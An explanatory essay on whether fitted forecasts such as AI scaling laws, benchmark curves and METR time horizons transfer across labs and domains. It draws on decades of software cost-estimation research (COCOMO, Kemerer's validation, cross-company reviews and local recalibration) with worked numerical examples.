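# Do AI capability forecasts transfer across labs, model families and task domains?

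## What a fitted forecast is and what it means for it to transfer

Most quantitative forecasts of artificial intelligence are fitted forecasts, which are formulas whose constants researchers estimate from past cases in order to predict new ones. A researcher measures existing models, for example by how well each one predicts text or what share of a test it passes, finds a formula that closely matches the measurements, and uses it to predict the result for a model that nobody has built or tested yet. AI developers use these forecasts to decide how large a model to train, and safety researchers use them to judge how soon a dangerous ability might appear.

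The past cases always come from a particular source, such as one laboratory's models or one collection of programming tasks. People then use the formula elsewhere, for example to predict the progress of a rival laboratory that publishes little, or performance on legal work. The formula transfers if it still predicts well there.

Software engineers faced the same problem decades earlier when estimating the cost of writing programs, and their experience is the closest thing AI forecasters have to a guide. *Software Development Cost Estimation Approaches* dates serious research on cost models to a 1965 study of 169 software projects, and by the late 1970s several rival formulas were in use. A company that adopted one usually relied on constants fitted to other companies' projects, so researchers had to find out how well those constants transferred and how to correct them.

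### Four formulas

COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, is the easiest of the formulas to read. Barry Boehm developed it after a manager at the aerospace company TRW complained, in 1976, that he was signing software bids of $50 million and nobody could tell him why the figure was not $30 million or $100 million. Menzies, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation*, tell the story; Boehm was one of them. The current version, COCOMO II, has this form:

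effort = a × size^b × (product of 17 attribute multipliers)

Effort is in person-months, and size is in thousands of lines of code. The constant a is 2.94. The exponent b starts at 0.91 and grows with five ratings of the project, among them team cohesion and the maturity of the company's process. Each multiplier equals 1 for an ordinary project and moves up or down with the rating of an attribute such as required reliability or programmer ability. The lowest rating for analyst ability, for example, multiplies effort by 1.42. The Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) gives the example of an ordinary project of 100,000 lines with b at 1.15, which has an estimated effort of 2.94 × 100^1.15, or 586.6 person-months. Because b is above 1, a program twice as long takes about 2.2 times the effort.

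Boehm's group fitted these constants on 161 projects from companies, government bodies and non-profit organisations. COCOMO includes staff skill, but only as someone's rating on a coarse scale. Boehm, Abts and Chulani's table of what each cost model considers shows no explicit factor in COCOMO II for the type of application or for security. These still affect cost, and the constants include their average effect across the 161 projects. This causes errors when someone estimates a project where they differ from the average.

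The loss scaling law has the same power-law core. A language model trains by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens it is trained on. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not perfectly predictable. A/N^α is the added loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the added loss from training on a finite amount of text. *Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) gives the original constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these constants, a model with 70 billion parameters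 and 1.4 trillion training tokens should have a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the five constants to more than 400 models, all from DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They chose the values that brought the logarithm of the predicted loss closest to the logarithm of the observed loss, using a penalty that gives little weight to outlying runs. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026), which uses the same formula, notes that fitting its five constants requires runs across a broad grid of model sizes and data amounts, whereas fitting a plain curve of loss against computing power requires only the best run at each compute budget.

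The formula has no term for text quality, optimiser, batch size or learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters). Hoffmann and colleagues set most of these by existing rules of thumb and matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of the run. A lab with cleaner text or different training settings may therefore need different constants, and the formula can't be used to predict whether they would be higher or lower.

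Few people care about loss for its own sake. They want to know what a model can do, and for that they usually turn to benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score. A score cannot fall much below the guessing rate or rise above 100%, so it cannot follow a power law all the way. Forecasters commonly plot it against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training (roughly 6 × N × D), and fit an S-shaped curve:

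score = g + (u − g) / (1 + (M/C)^k)

C is the compute, g is the score from guessing, u is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the score is halfway between g and u, and k sets how fast the score climbs around that midpoint. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses a curve with a ceiling, a midpoint and a rate of climb for reinforcement learning. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) instead predicts a model's loss on a task, then converts the loss into accuracy with an S-curve fitted separately for each task. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) rescales accuracy to remove the effect of guessing and models the logarithm of the result as a power law in compute.

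The points for such a curve often come from one benchmark and a set of small models that share a training recipe. Because compute is the only input, the curve predicts the same score for two models with equal compute, even if one trained on far more text resembling the test or had extra training afterwards to follow instructions.

The time horizon drops compute altogether. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it at METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. The calculation has two stages. For each AI agent (a model with tools and a program that lets it act step by step), they fit a logistic curve, a falling S-curve, to its successes and failures:

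probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This β is unrelated to the one in the loss law. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half. For an agent with a horizon of 60 minutes and a steepness of 0.6, using logarithms to base 2, predicted success is 65% on half-hour tasks, 35% on two-hour tasks and 23% on four-hour tasks. It is 80% on tasks of about 12 minutes.

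In the second stage they draw a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons:

log h = c + d × release date

With base-2 logarithms and dates in years, the doubling time is 1/d years. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) stress in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that release dates play no part in estimating any model's horizon, so the fitting method does not itself create the growth in horizons.

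METR fits the curves on tasks that come mostly from software work, and the line on leading models from several developers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the latest version adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. The line depends only on the date, which stands in for compute, data, training method and money. The human times come mainly from skilled outsiders who have never seen the code before, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do every intellectual task that takes such a person two hours. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that the agent works for two hours.

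### Transfer, extrapolation and drift

Transfer concerns where a new case comes from, which may be a company, a laboratory, a kind of task or a model family. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) strictly defines a scaled family as a set of models that differ only in their number of parameters and training tokens. In practice, a model family is a group of models of different sizes that one developer trained with much the same architecture, data and method. Brand names are a poor guide to model families because a developer may change the data and training method between two generations sold under one name, which makes them two families for forecasting purposes.

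Extrapolation means applying a fitted law beyond the range of its data, but to models from the same source. Hoffmann and colleagues did this when they fitted their law on models of up to 16 billion parameters and then used it to plan one of 70 billion. If another laboratory had used their constants for its own 7-billion-parameter model, it would have relied on transfer instead, because the size was within the fitted range but the source was different. Extrapolation and transfer can fail independently. For example, a law may hold over a hundredfold increase in size within one family but be wrong at every size for a similar family.

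Drift is a change in the relation itself, which can happen even when the source and the range of sizes stay the same. If a company's programmers get better tools, a cost formula fitted on its old projects will overestimate the cost of new ones. Boehm, Abts and Chulani say that the pace of change in software technology challenges all the estimation techniques they survey. They name unprecedented situations as the main difficulty for models based on past experience. Such situations can include both extrapolation and transfer.

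Real forecasts tend to combine all three. Someone who fits a line to one developer's models up to 2025 and uses it to predict another developer's largest model of 2027 is transferring, extrapolating and assuming no drift. If the prediction fails, the failure alone won't show which step went wrong. These distinctions also matter when reading a hold-out test, in which the researcher leaves some cases out of the fitting and judges the formula only on those. Leaving out random models, or the last project on a list, tests prediction for sources already included in the fit. A test of transfer has to leave out the entire family or company, and ideally compares it with sources included in the fit over similar sizes and dates.

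### Form, slope, level and ranking

Some parts of a formula can transfer when others do not, so whether it transfers is a separate question for its form, slope and level. The form is the formula's shape, such as a power law, an S-curve or a straight line in logarithms. The slope is how fast the prediction changes with the input. The level is the constant that moves all the predictions up or down together.

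| Forecast | Input | Slope | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCOMO | program size | b | a |
| Loss scaling law | parameters N, tokens D | α and β | E, with A and B scaling their own terms |
| Benchmark curve | compute C | k | M |
| Time-horizon trend | release date | d | c |

A numerical example shows why this distinction matters. Suppose effort at a company follows 2.94 × size^1.15, with all multipliers at 1, and the company borrows a model from elsewhere. The borrowed model might have a level that is 50% too high, or it might have the right level but an exponent of 1.25, which is 0.1 too high.

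| Size (thousand lines) | True effort (person-months) | Estimate with level 1.5 times too high | Estimate with exponent 0.1 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42 | 62 (1.50 times the truth) | 52 (1.26 times) |
| 100 | 587 | 880 (1.50 times) | 930 (1.58 times) |
| 200 | 1,302 | 1,953 (1.50 times) | 2,211 (1.70 times) |

An error in the level multiplies every estimate by the same factor, so the company could detect it from one typical finished project and correct it by dividing by that factor. An error of 0.1 in the exponent multiplies each estimate by size^0.1, which grows with the project. If the company rescaled the second model to be right at 100,000 lines, its estimates would be 21% too low at 10,000 lines and 7% too high at 200,000. A wrong exponent is easy to miss because it has little effect on projects close to the size used for rescaling.

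COCOMO's attributes also divide into those that affect level and those that affect slope. In slides on COCOMO II, the software-measurement group PSM (1998) distinguished the multipliers, which change effort by the same proportion at any project size, from the ratings inside the exponent, which affect big projects much more than small ones. Misjudging the programmers is a level error because their rating is a multiplier, whereas process maturity is in the exponent, so misjudging it is a slope error.

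Time horizons behave the same way, with dates in place of sizes. If a laboratory is always a year behind the leaders and horizons double every six months, its horizon is a quarter of theirs on any given date, and a forecaster who knows the lag can correct for it. If the laboratory's horizon instead doubles every eight months and the forecaster assumes six, the forecast is twice the true value after two years and four times the true value after four.

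This is also why a trend in horizons can be more trustworthy than the individual horizons. If the people who set the human times all took twice as long as the workers a forecast is about, every horizon would double but the doubling time would stay the same. Kwa and colleagues similarly put more confidence in the slope than in any one model's horizon, because an easy sample of tasks raises the estimates for all models together. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which reanalyses the data with uncertain human times, therefore checks the horizons and the doubling time separately.

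On a benchmark curve that runs from 0 to 100%, a wrong midpoint M multiplies the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) by a constant factor, but not the score itself. With k at 1, setting M to half its true value doubles the odds, which turns a true score of 50% into a forecast of 67% but a true 95% into only 97%. The same level error therefore changes the score much more in the middle of the curve than near the top. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) builds on the idea that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. If that is right, the curves of two families have the same shape and one sits further along the compute axis, so form and slope transfer but the level has to come from the new family.

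Borrowing only the form of a fitted curve assumes the least, because every constant is estimated afresh, but the form can still be wrong. METR's curve assumes that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of task time rises. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by letting the line bend. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the assumption can mislead because the fit is very sensitive to results on the easiest tasks and tends to come out too shallow, which pushes the 50% horizon up and the 80% horizon down.

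Sometimes a forecast only has to put cases in the right order. A COCOMO model whose level is 50% too high still ranks every project correctly, so it can identify the cheaper of two projects even though it is no use for setting a budget. Similarly, whether a laboratory should use extra compute for a larger model or for more text depends on the exponents of the loss law. Hoffmann and colleagues derive that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power β/(α + β). Because E does not appear in that expression, a laboratory whose text is harder to predict could still use it with borrowed exponents, even though every loss forecast it made with a borrowed E would be too low. If the borrowed exponents were wrong, however, the laboratory could rank the options in the wrong order.

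### Measuring the error

Both fields usually measure accuracy by relative error, which is the absolute gap between the estimate and the actual value, divided by the actual value. An estimate of 130 person-months for a project that took 100 has a relative error of 0.3, or 30%. Menzies and colleagues compute it for projects, and Choshen and colleagues compute it for losses under the name absolute relative error. An estimate of double the true effort scores 100%, but an estimate of half scores 50%, and any positive estimate that is too low scores below 100%. Averaging relative errors therefore favors methods that guess low.

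Cost researchers also report the share of estimates within 30% of the actual value, written PRED(.30) or PRED(30). If five projects have relative errors of 10%, 20%, 25%, 50% and 400%, the share is three out of five, but the average error is 101%, mostly because of one project. The share doesn't reflect the size of the misses, while one large miss can make the average high even when most estimates are close. Neither figure separates errors in level from errors in slope. The COCOMO model with the inflated level has no estimate within 30%, although dividing every estimate by the same number would make them all exact. The model with the wrong exponent is within 30% at 10,000 lines but not at the two larger sizes.

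The 30% standard needs to be adapted for AI forecasts. In the loss example above, 1.69 of the 1.94 is the floor E, which scale cannot reduce. A forecast that left out the penalty for model size would be 1.85, an error of about 4%. For loss, an error of a few per cent can therefore mean that the forecast has missed the entire effect of model size. For benchmark scores, the same error in points gives very different relative errors at the two ends of the scale. A forecast of 4% for a model that scores 2% has a relative error of 100%, while a forecast of 98% for a model that scores 96% has a relative error of about 2%, though both are two points too high. For time horizons, which range from seconds to many hours, the ratio of forecast to actual value is the more natural measure, because forecasts of double and half the actual value then count as equally wrong.

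## Software cost models outside the organisations they were fitted on

The best-known test of whether cost models transfer is Kemerer's *An Empirical Validation of Software Cost Estimation Models* (1986). It compared the estimates of four popular models with the work actually required for 15 finished projects at one national computer consulting company. The company built data-processing systems for businesses and non-profit organisations, mostly in COBOL, a language for business software. The average project had about 200,000 lines of code.

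Two of the models, the original 1981 version of COCOMO and Larry Putnam's SLIM, start from lines of code. SLIM also assumes that the number of people on a project rises and falls along a standard curve. Function Points, which Allan Albrecht developed at IBM, instead counts what a system does for its users, such as the inputs it accepts and the reports it produces. ESTIMACS, a commercial product, also avoids lines of code and uses facts that a manager can estimate early in a project.

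Kemerer computed the relative error of each model's raw estimates. He also fitted a straight line, actual effort = p + q × estimate, to see how accurate the estimates would be after correction. The line can correct estimates that are consistently too high or too low, but not estimates that rank projects in the wrong order.

The raw estimates were very poor, with average relative errors from 85% to 772%, many of them between 500% and 600%. After the correction, the best model, SLIM, explained 88% of the variation in actual effort.

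Arnuphaptrairong's (2016) survey of estimation accuracy lists Kemerer's individual estimates for the version of COCOMO that did best. It overestimated the work on all 15 projects, by factors from 1.8 to 37, with a median of 4. But it mostly ranked the projects correctly, giving the higher estimate to the project that took more work in 84 of the 105 possible pairs.

Rescaling the estimates would have removed only part of the error. If the firm had divided every estimate by 4, the average relative error would have fallen from 584% to 104%, but only three of the 15 estimates would have been within 30% of the actual effort. About half of the remaining error comes from one project that took 116 person-months and was originally estimated at 4,249. Without that project, the average would be 53%.

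The 88% is also less impressive than it looks. Kemerer fitted the line and measured its fit on the same 15 projects, and one of those projects dominates the result. It took 1,107 person-months, more than three times as many as the next largest, and accounts for about 81% of the variation in effort, so a model can score well just by giving that project a very high estimate. Removing one or two projects also changes COCOMO's score greatly. A straight line through its estimates explains 63% of the variation across all 15 projects, 5% without the largest, and 55% without both the largest and the one with the 4,249-month estimate.

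ESTIMACS and Function Points had much smaller raw errors than the other two models, although their estimates correlated less well with actual effort. Kemerer attributed the smaller errors to both models' origins in business data processing, which was also the firm's line of work. In the 1987 journal version, *An empirical validation of software cost estimation models*, he concluded that the models from other environments had a significant need for calibration.

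COCOMO came from TRW, whose work included embedded, command-and-control, engineering and scientific software, according to Menzies and colleagues. A forerunner of the model came within 30% of the actual effort on 19 of 20 TRW projects, though it had been built using TRW's own data. *Cost Models for Future Software Life Cycle Processes*, in which COCOMO's developers introduced its second version, acknowledges the model's increasing difficulty with business software, citing Kemerer.

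Even Function Points, despite its similar origins, had an average error of 103%. Two of the errors that Arnuphaptrairong lists for it, 327% and 104%, are possible only if the formula gave negative estimates, of about −53 and −3 person-months. Both projects were among the firm's three smallest. A linear formula with a negative constant can give negative estimates for small systems. Rescaling would not fix this, because the problem is the form of the formula.

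Kemerer entered the line counts of the finished programs into COCOMO and SLIM. He warned that this could make the two models look more accurate than they would be for a manager, who has to guess the size beforehand. The effect may be small. Mathew, Menzies and Hihn (2016) found in *Impacts of Bad ESP (Early Size Predictions) on Software Effort Estimation* that many early size estimates are wrong by up to 100%, but that errors of this size add very little to the error in estimated effort.

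Other tests also found large errors. Arnuphaptrairong reports a 1985 study in which COCOMO had an average error of 166% on 33 projects. In his own test on 13 student projects, Function Points overestimated effort every time, by an average of 1,624%. He then tried other published rates for converting function points into hours. Five of them, ranging from 2.2 to 18.3 hours per point, gave average errors from 189% to 1,894% on the same projects. Student projects are a poor guide to industry, but these estimates depended heavily on which published conversion rate was used.

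### Models fitted on many companies' projects

Instead of a published formula, a company can use a cross-company model, fitted on a shared database of projects from many organisations, or a within-company model, fitted only on its own projects. *Protocol for Systematic Review of Within- and Cross-Company Estimation Models*, by Kitchenham, Mendes and Travassos, sets out a plan for reviewing studies that compared the two. The review was meant to help companies with few projects decide whether to rely on other companies' data. It excluded studies that compared a company's own model with a general one such as COCOMO, so it did not repeat Kemerer's test.

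By 1990 some researchers were advising companies to build cost models only from their own projects. In 1999 Katrina Maxwell and colleagues found a within-company model more accurate than a cross-company one, while Lionel Briand and colleagues reported that cross-company models could be just as accurate. Further studies over the next five years had similarly mixed results.

Even one comparison between a cross-company model and a company's own model can be hard to interpret, as the protocol's summary of Maxwell's study shows. The European Space Agency's database held 108 projects from 37 companies in eight countries. One company had supplied 29 of them, and Maxwell's team fitted that company's model on 20 and kept nine for testing. The cross-company model produced estimates for only four of the nine, and the company's own model for six. The cross-company estimates had the lower average relative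 error, 36% against 65%. But only one of them was within 25% of actual effort, compared with three from the company's own model, and they barely correlated with actual effort (0.16, against 0.96 for the company's own model). Which model was more accurate therefore depends on the measure, and Kitchenham and colleagues classed the study as inconclusive.

The review *Cross versus Within-Company Cost Estimation Studies* (Kitchenham, Mendes and Travassos, 2007) found ten papers, seven of which gave independent results. Three of the seven found cross-company models as good as within-company models, and four found them significantly worse. *Comparing local and global software effort estimation models* (MacDonell and Shepperd, 2007), a parallel review of the same question, found three studies that favored cross-company models, five that favored within-company models and two that supported neither.

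*Cross- vs. within-company cost estimation studies revisited* (Ferrucci, 2014) extended the search to 2013 and found 11 more papers. Two did not present independent results and one was inconclusive. Of the other eight, two found no significant difference, two found a difference in some trials but not in others, and four found a significant difference, in one case favouring the cross-company model.

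| Review | Studies counted | Cross-company as good or better | Cross-company worse | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchenham and colleagues | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| MacDonell and Shepperd | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Ferrucci | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The two reviews from 2007 drew on much the same literature, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence. Kitchenham's review and its extension together cover 15 studies. The cross-company model did at least as well in six, did worse in seven and had mixed results in two. A company could hardly predict from these totals alone which result it would get.

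The totals also don't show how large the differences were. Kitchenham and colleagues could not calculate an average effect because the studies' procedures differed too much, and MacDonell and Shepperd asked for common measures and ways of reporting results. "Not significantly worse" is also a weak finding when a study has few test projects. With only ten, a cross-company model could have noticeably larger errors without the difference being statistically significant.

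### Why the studies disagree

The size of the company's own data set and the testing method seem to affect the result. Kitchenham and colleagues found that every study that used leave-one-out testing on fewer than 20 within-company projects favored the within-company model. In leave-one-out testing, a researcher fits the model on all projects but one, estimates the one left out, and repeats this for every project. This suits small samples because each fit uses almost all the data.

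Their protocol nevertheless rates it the worst option in theory, because its results are mathematically tied to those of a test with nothing held out. For an ordinary regression, the link is simple:

error on the left-out project = error in the full fit / (1 − leverage)

Leverage measures how strongly a project pulls the fitted line towards itself, and its average is the number of constants divided by the number of projects. With two constants and 16 projects, the average leverage is 1/8, so the error on a typical left-out project is only about 14% larger than its error in the full fit. If the researcher has already used all 16 projects to choose the variables or remove unusual cases, the left-out project isn't truly unseen. Leave-one-out testing also uses data from later projects to estimate earlier ones, which a manager could not do. A separate test set, such as all projects that started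 after a certain date, is preferable under the protocol.

Ferrucci found a different pattern in the later papers, where the studies that reported significant differences had larger within-company data sets. The patterns may differ because large samples can reveal modest differences that small ones miss, while some of the early small studies used testing methods that favoured the within-company model. There are so few studies, and they differ in so many other ways, that neither pattern is strong evidence about the effect of sample size.

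Data quality is another possible reason. Before the review, Kitchenham and Mendes noticed that the studies in which cross-company models did well used databases with strict quality controls on data collection. If one company records unpaid overtime and another doesn't, or they count lines of code differently, the difference in record-keeping will appear as a difference in productivity in a model fitted on both. Inconsistent measurement may therefore explain part of the apparent failure to transfer.

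The projects may also be too different, and company boundaries are only a rough guide to how different they are. Minku argues in *On the Terms Within- and Cross-Company in Software Effort Estimation* that the two terms can mislead because one company's projects may be very unlike each other. Before COCOMO, for example, TRW had a cost model that worked well for part of its software business but fitted the rest poorly. Conversely, a bank may learn more from another bank's projects than from its own mobile game projects.

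Still, the company often matters a lot. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Productivity Over Time* cites an earlier analysis by Maxwell and Pekka Forselius, which found that company and business sector were the most important variables for explaining productivity. Productivity mostly affects the level of a cost formula. Ferrucci therefore advises choosing past projects for their quality and similarity, and found some evidence that a larger sample does not by itself improve accuracy.

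Chen, Yang and colleagues, in *Measuring the Heterogeneity of Cross-company Dataset*, tried to measure how mixed a database is before anyone fits a model on it. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Fit a local COCOMO model for each organisation in the database by adjusting its two general constants, and make a copy of the data in which each local model's estimates replace the actual efforts.
2. Draw about 90% of the projects at random, fit a general model on them, and repeat this dozens of times for both the original and the copy.
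3. For each constant, test whether its average value differs between the two versions.

Heterogeneity is the share of constants for which the test gives a p-value below 0.025, meaning that a difference that large would rarely arise by chance. It was 14 of 17 constants for 91 NASA projects from four centers, and 23 of 25 for 158 COCOMO II projects from 14 organisations. The second database looks more varied, since its projects also differ more in size and effort.

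The measure has a serious weakness, though, because a user could make almost any database look heterogeneous by taking more random draws. The draws overlap heavily, but the test treats them as independent samples. For the team-cohesion constant, the p-value fell from 0.12 with 36 draws to 0.06 with 48 and 0.025 with 60, all on the same projects.

*Bellwethers* (2017) describes stability tests on COCOMO in which only the coefficient for lines of code was stable, while dozens of others varied enormously. If this holds generally, the effect of program size is safer to reuse in another organisation than the separate effects of staff skill or required reliability. Unstable coefficients don't always ruin the estimates. When skilled analysts and skilled programmers tend to work on the same projects, a fit may give too much weight to one group's skill and too little to the other's, but the errors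 largely cancel. They stop cancelling in a company where the two kinds of skill don't occur together.

### Published constants that worked elsewhere

Kemerer's results suggest that COCOMO II would do badly with unadjusted constants. Menzies and colleagues tested this by applying the constants published in 2000 to projects dating from 1970 to 2010. All four of their data sets already recorded each project's size and the 22 attributes that COCOMO II requires.

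The study compared COCOMO II, using its published constants, with methods that learned from the local projects. These included COCONUT, which retunes only COCOMO II's two general constants; CART, which repeatedly splits past projects into groups with similar effort; and TEAK, which discards groups of past projects with inconsistent efforts and estimates from similar projects among those that remain. In the leave-one-out test, these methods could learn from every local project except the one they had to estimate, while the published COCOMO II learned from none.

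The study's measure, standardised error, divides a method's absolute error by the average error from picking another project's effort at random, then multiplies by 100. Zero is perfect and 100 is as bad as random guessing. The median errors were:

| Data set | Projects | COCOMO II, published constants | COCOMO II, retuned by COCONUT | CART | TEAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COC81 (1970 to 1980) | 63 | 3 | 4 | 13 | 15 |
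| NASA93 (up to 1993) | 92 | 15 | 13 | 34 | 37 |
| COC05 (up to 2005) | 93 | 13 | 22 | 14 | 33 |
| NASA10 (up to 2010) | 17 | 34 | 41 | 46 | 87 |

No method did significantly better than COCOMO II with its published constants on any of the four sets. CART matched it statistically on COC05 and NASA10, and COCONUT did so on every set except COC05, where it was significantly worse. Estimates based only on the three past projects closest in size were significantly worse than COCOMO II's on NASA93 and COC05, with median errors of 35 and 22 respectively.

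The COC81 result is weak evidence about transfer because COCOMO II's constants were derived partly from those 63 projects. The other three sets do not overlap with that data. The error on NASA10 is more than twice that on the other two, which could indicate drift, but the locally trained methods also did worse there and the set has only 17 projects. Errors also varied widely around the medians. The middle half of COCOMO II's errors spanned 50 points or more on each of the three new sets, so many individual estimates were still poor.

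Even so, the contrast with Kemerer's firm is large. On the same scale, COCOMO's median error on his 15 projects was about 210, roughly twice the error of guessing at random from the firm's other projects.

Shared definitions are probably part of the reason. Every project in Menzies's data had been rated on COCOMO's own scales. By the study's calculation, these ratings can change the estimate for a program of a given size by a factor of up to about 856 × size^0.25, with size in thousands of lines, which is over 2,500 at 100,000 lines. Real projects never combine all the best or all the worst ratings, but the ratings can still capture differences between organisations that would otherwise appear as errors in the level of the estimates. Menzies and colleagues concluded that the choice of data to collect may matter more than the choice of method.

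That can't be the whole explanation, because the version of COCOMO that did best in Kemerer's study also used rated attributes. The kind of project seems to matter too. Two of the three new sets came from NASA, and COCOMO grew out of aerospace work, whereas Kemerer's firm wrote business systems. COCOMO II was also based on 161 projects, compared with 63 for the 1981 model. Organisations that keep records in COCOMO's format may rate projects more consistently than newcomers would. And if anyone rated a project after it had finished, knowing how hard it had been could have influenced the ratings and made the formula look more accurate than it would be in advance.

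The evidence doesn't show which of these explanations matters most. An informative test would apply COCOMO II unchanged to business projects that trained raters had scored before work began. Menzies and colleagues acknowledge that not every project fits the COCOMO format and that their results may not extend to other data. They also have an interest in the outcome, since Boehm, a co-author, created the model. However, three of the four data sets are public, and others can repeat the analysis.

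A company that wants to adjust the constants may not need many projects. Menzies and colleagues retuned COCOMO II on only four or eight projects picked at random and kept the published effects of the attributes. The following are the median errors for the versions that kept all the attributes, though with a simpler rating scale of below normal, normal and above normal:

| Data set | Published constants | Retuned on 8 projects | Retuned on 4 projects |
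|---|---|---|---|
| COC81 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| NASA93 | 14 | 17 | 18 |
| COC05 | 13 | 19 | 23 |
| NASA10 | 34 | 40 | 47 |

They took this as evidence that four to eight projects are enough to learn good predictions, and most of the errors are only slightly larger than those of the full model. But the retuned versions in this table did worse than the published constants on every set. The best result came on NASA93, where a version retuned on eight projects with half of the attributes removed had an error of 13 against 14. When borrowed constants already suit a company, retuning them on a few local projects can add more noise than information. The constants did not suit Kemerer's firm, and even a crude correction would have removed most of the error.

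The constants also worked for projects finished up to ten years after the constants were published. This is some evidence against drift, but only for the kinds of software in the data. Menzies and colleagues still thought it was time to revise COCOMO II because of changes such as cloud services, phone apps and agile development, in which teams build and revise software in short cycles.

### Predicting defects in other projects

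Software engineers have also tested transfer through cross-project defect prediction, in which a model learns from the code and bug records of some projects and then flags files likely to contain bugs in another. Hosseini, Turhan and Gunarathna (2019), in *A systematic literature review and meta-analysis on cross project defect prediction*, reviewed 30 studies and concluded that the method needed more research before it could be trusted in practice. Selecting or transforming the borrowed data improved recall, the share of buggy parts that a model finds, but reduced precision, the share of its warnings that are correct. They found a similar trade-off when they compared cross-project models with models trained on the project itself. Part of this could come from models overestimating how common bugs are, which would make them flag more files, catching more of the faulty ones but raising more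 false alarms. Cross-project models won these comparisons more often on two data collections, one of them from NASA. *A systematic mapping study on cross-project defect prediction* (2017) found that researchers used different data, measures and underlying models and seldom repeated earlier methods, which made results hard to compare, as in the cost reviews.

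## Recalibrating software cost models with local data

A company whose borrowed cost model gives bad estimates can correct it with data from its own finished projects. The simplest correction multiplies every estimate by the same factor. A second also re-estimates the exponent on program size, and a full recalibration re-estimates the effect of every attribute, such as staff skill or required reliability. Each step can remove errors that a simpler correction leaves, but it needs more data because the company has to estimate more constants from the same few projects.

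### Correcting the level

A level correction multiplies every estimate by the same number. Suppose a borrowed model predicts 100, 300 and 900 person-months for three finished projects that really took 20, 75 and 180:

| Borrowed estimate | Actual effort | Actual ÷ estimate | Corrected estimate | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 21.5 | 400% | 8% |
| 300 | 75 | 0.25 | 64.6 | 300% | 14% |
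| 900 | 180 | 0.20 | 193.9 | 400% | 8% |

The correction is the geometric mean of the three ratios, which is the cube root of 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.20, or 0.215. If one estimate is double the actual effort and another is half, the ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their geometric mean is 1, so the two errors cancel out, whereas their ordinary average is 1.25.

The errors of 8% to 14% are artificially low because the company calculated the correction from the same three projects. If it instead calculates the correction for each project from the other two, the errors are 12%, 20% and 12%.

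The Center for Software Engineering's manual describes the same method for COCOMO II. The user estimates the effort for each finished project without the constant a, subtracts the natural logarithm of that estimate from the natural logarithm of the actual effort, and averages the differences. Raising e to the power of this average gives the local value of a. In the manual's example, calibrating on eight projects lowers the constant from 2.94 to 2.62, which reduces every estimate by 11%.

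The manual recommends using at least five projects, but a correction based on five is still quite uncertain. If a model comes within 30% of the actual effort on three quarters of projects, its typical error is about 27%, assuming the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A correction based on five such projects would typically be off by about 12%, and one based on 20 projects by about 6%. A five-project correction would therefore have helped Kemerer's firm, where the typical estimate was four times too high, but it could easily make a model worse if its estimates were already within 10% of actual effort on average. This may be why retuning on four or eight projects did not improve on COCOMO II's published constants in the 2016 tests.

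Some level errors come from differences in definitions. A COCOMO person-month is 152 working hours, and the model counts project managers but not secretaries or higher management. If a company counts differently, a level correction removes the effect even if nobody identifies the differences, as long as the company keeps its records consistently. Boehm's team, in *Cost Estimation* (2000), a special issue of the US defence software journal CrossTalk, gives a merger as a good reason to recalibrate, because the new owner may define the end of a project differently or charge different employees to it.

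### Correcting the exponent

A level correction cannot fix a model that is right for small programs and too high for large ones. For that, the company also has to estimate the exponent, which it can do by fitting a straight line to logarithms:

log(effort ÷ multipliers) = log a + b × log(size)

The slope of the line is the local exponent. In COCOMO II, the company can re-estimate the exponent's base value of 0.91 and keep the contributions of the five ratings unchanged.

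Another option is to fit a line to the logarithms of the model's estimates and the actual efforts. A slope of 1 means the borrowed model already scales correctly. The three projects above give a slope of exactly 1, because both the estimates and the actual efforts rise ninefold from the smallest project to the largest. Correcting the exponent would therefore not improve the estimates for these projects.

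The exponent is hard to estimate from projects of similar size. Suppose a company has eight projects spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10,000 and 100,000 lines, and a typical error of 27%. The uncertainty in its exponent would be about 0.13. In the first section's example, an error of only 0.1 made the estimate for a 200,000-line program 70% too high. If the eight projects ranged from 1,000 to 1 million lines, the uncertainty would fall to about 0.04.

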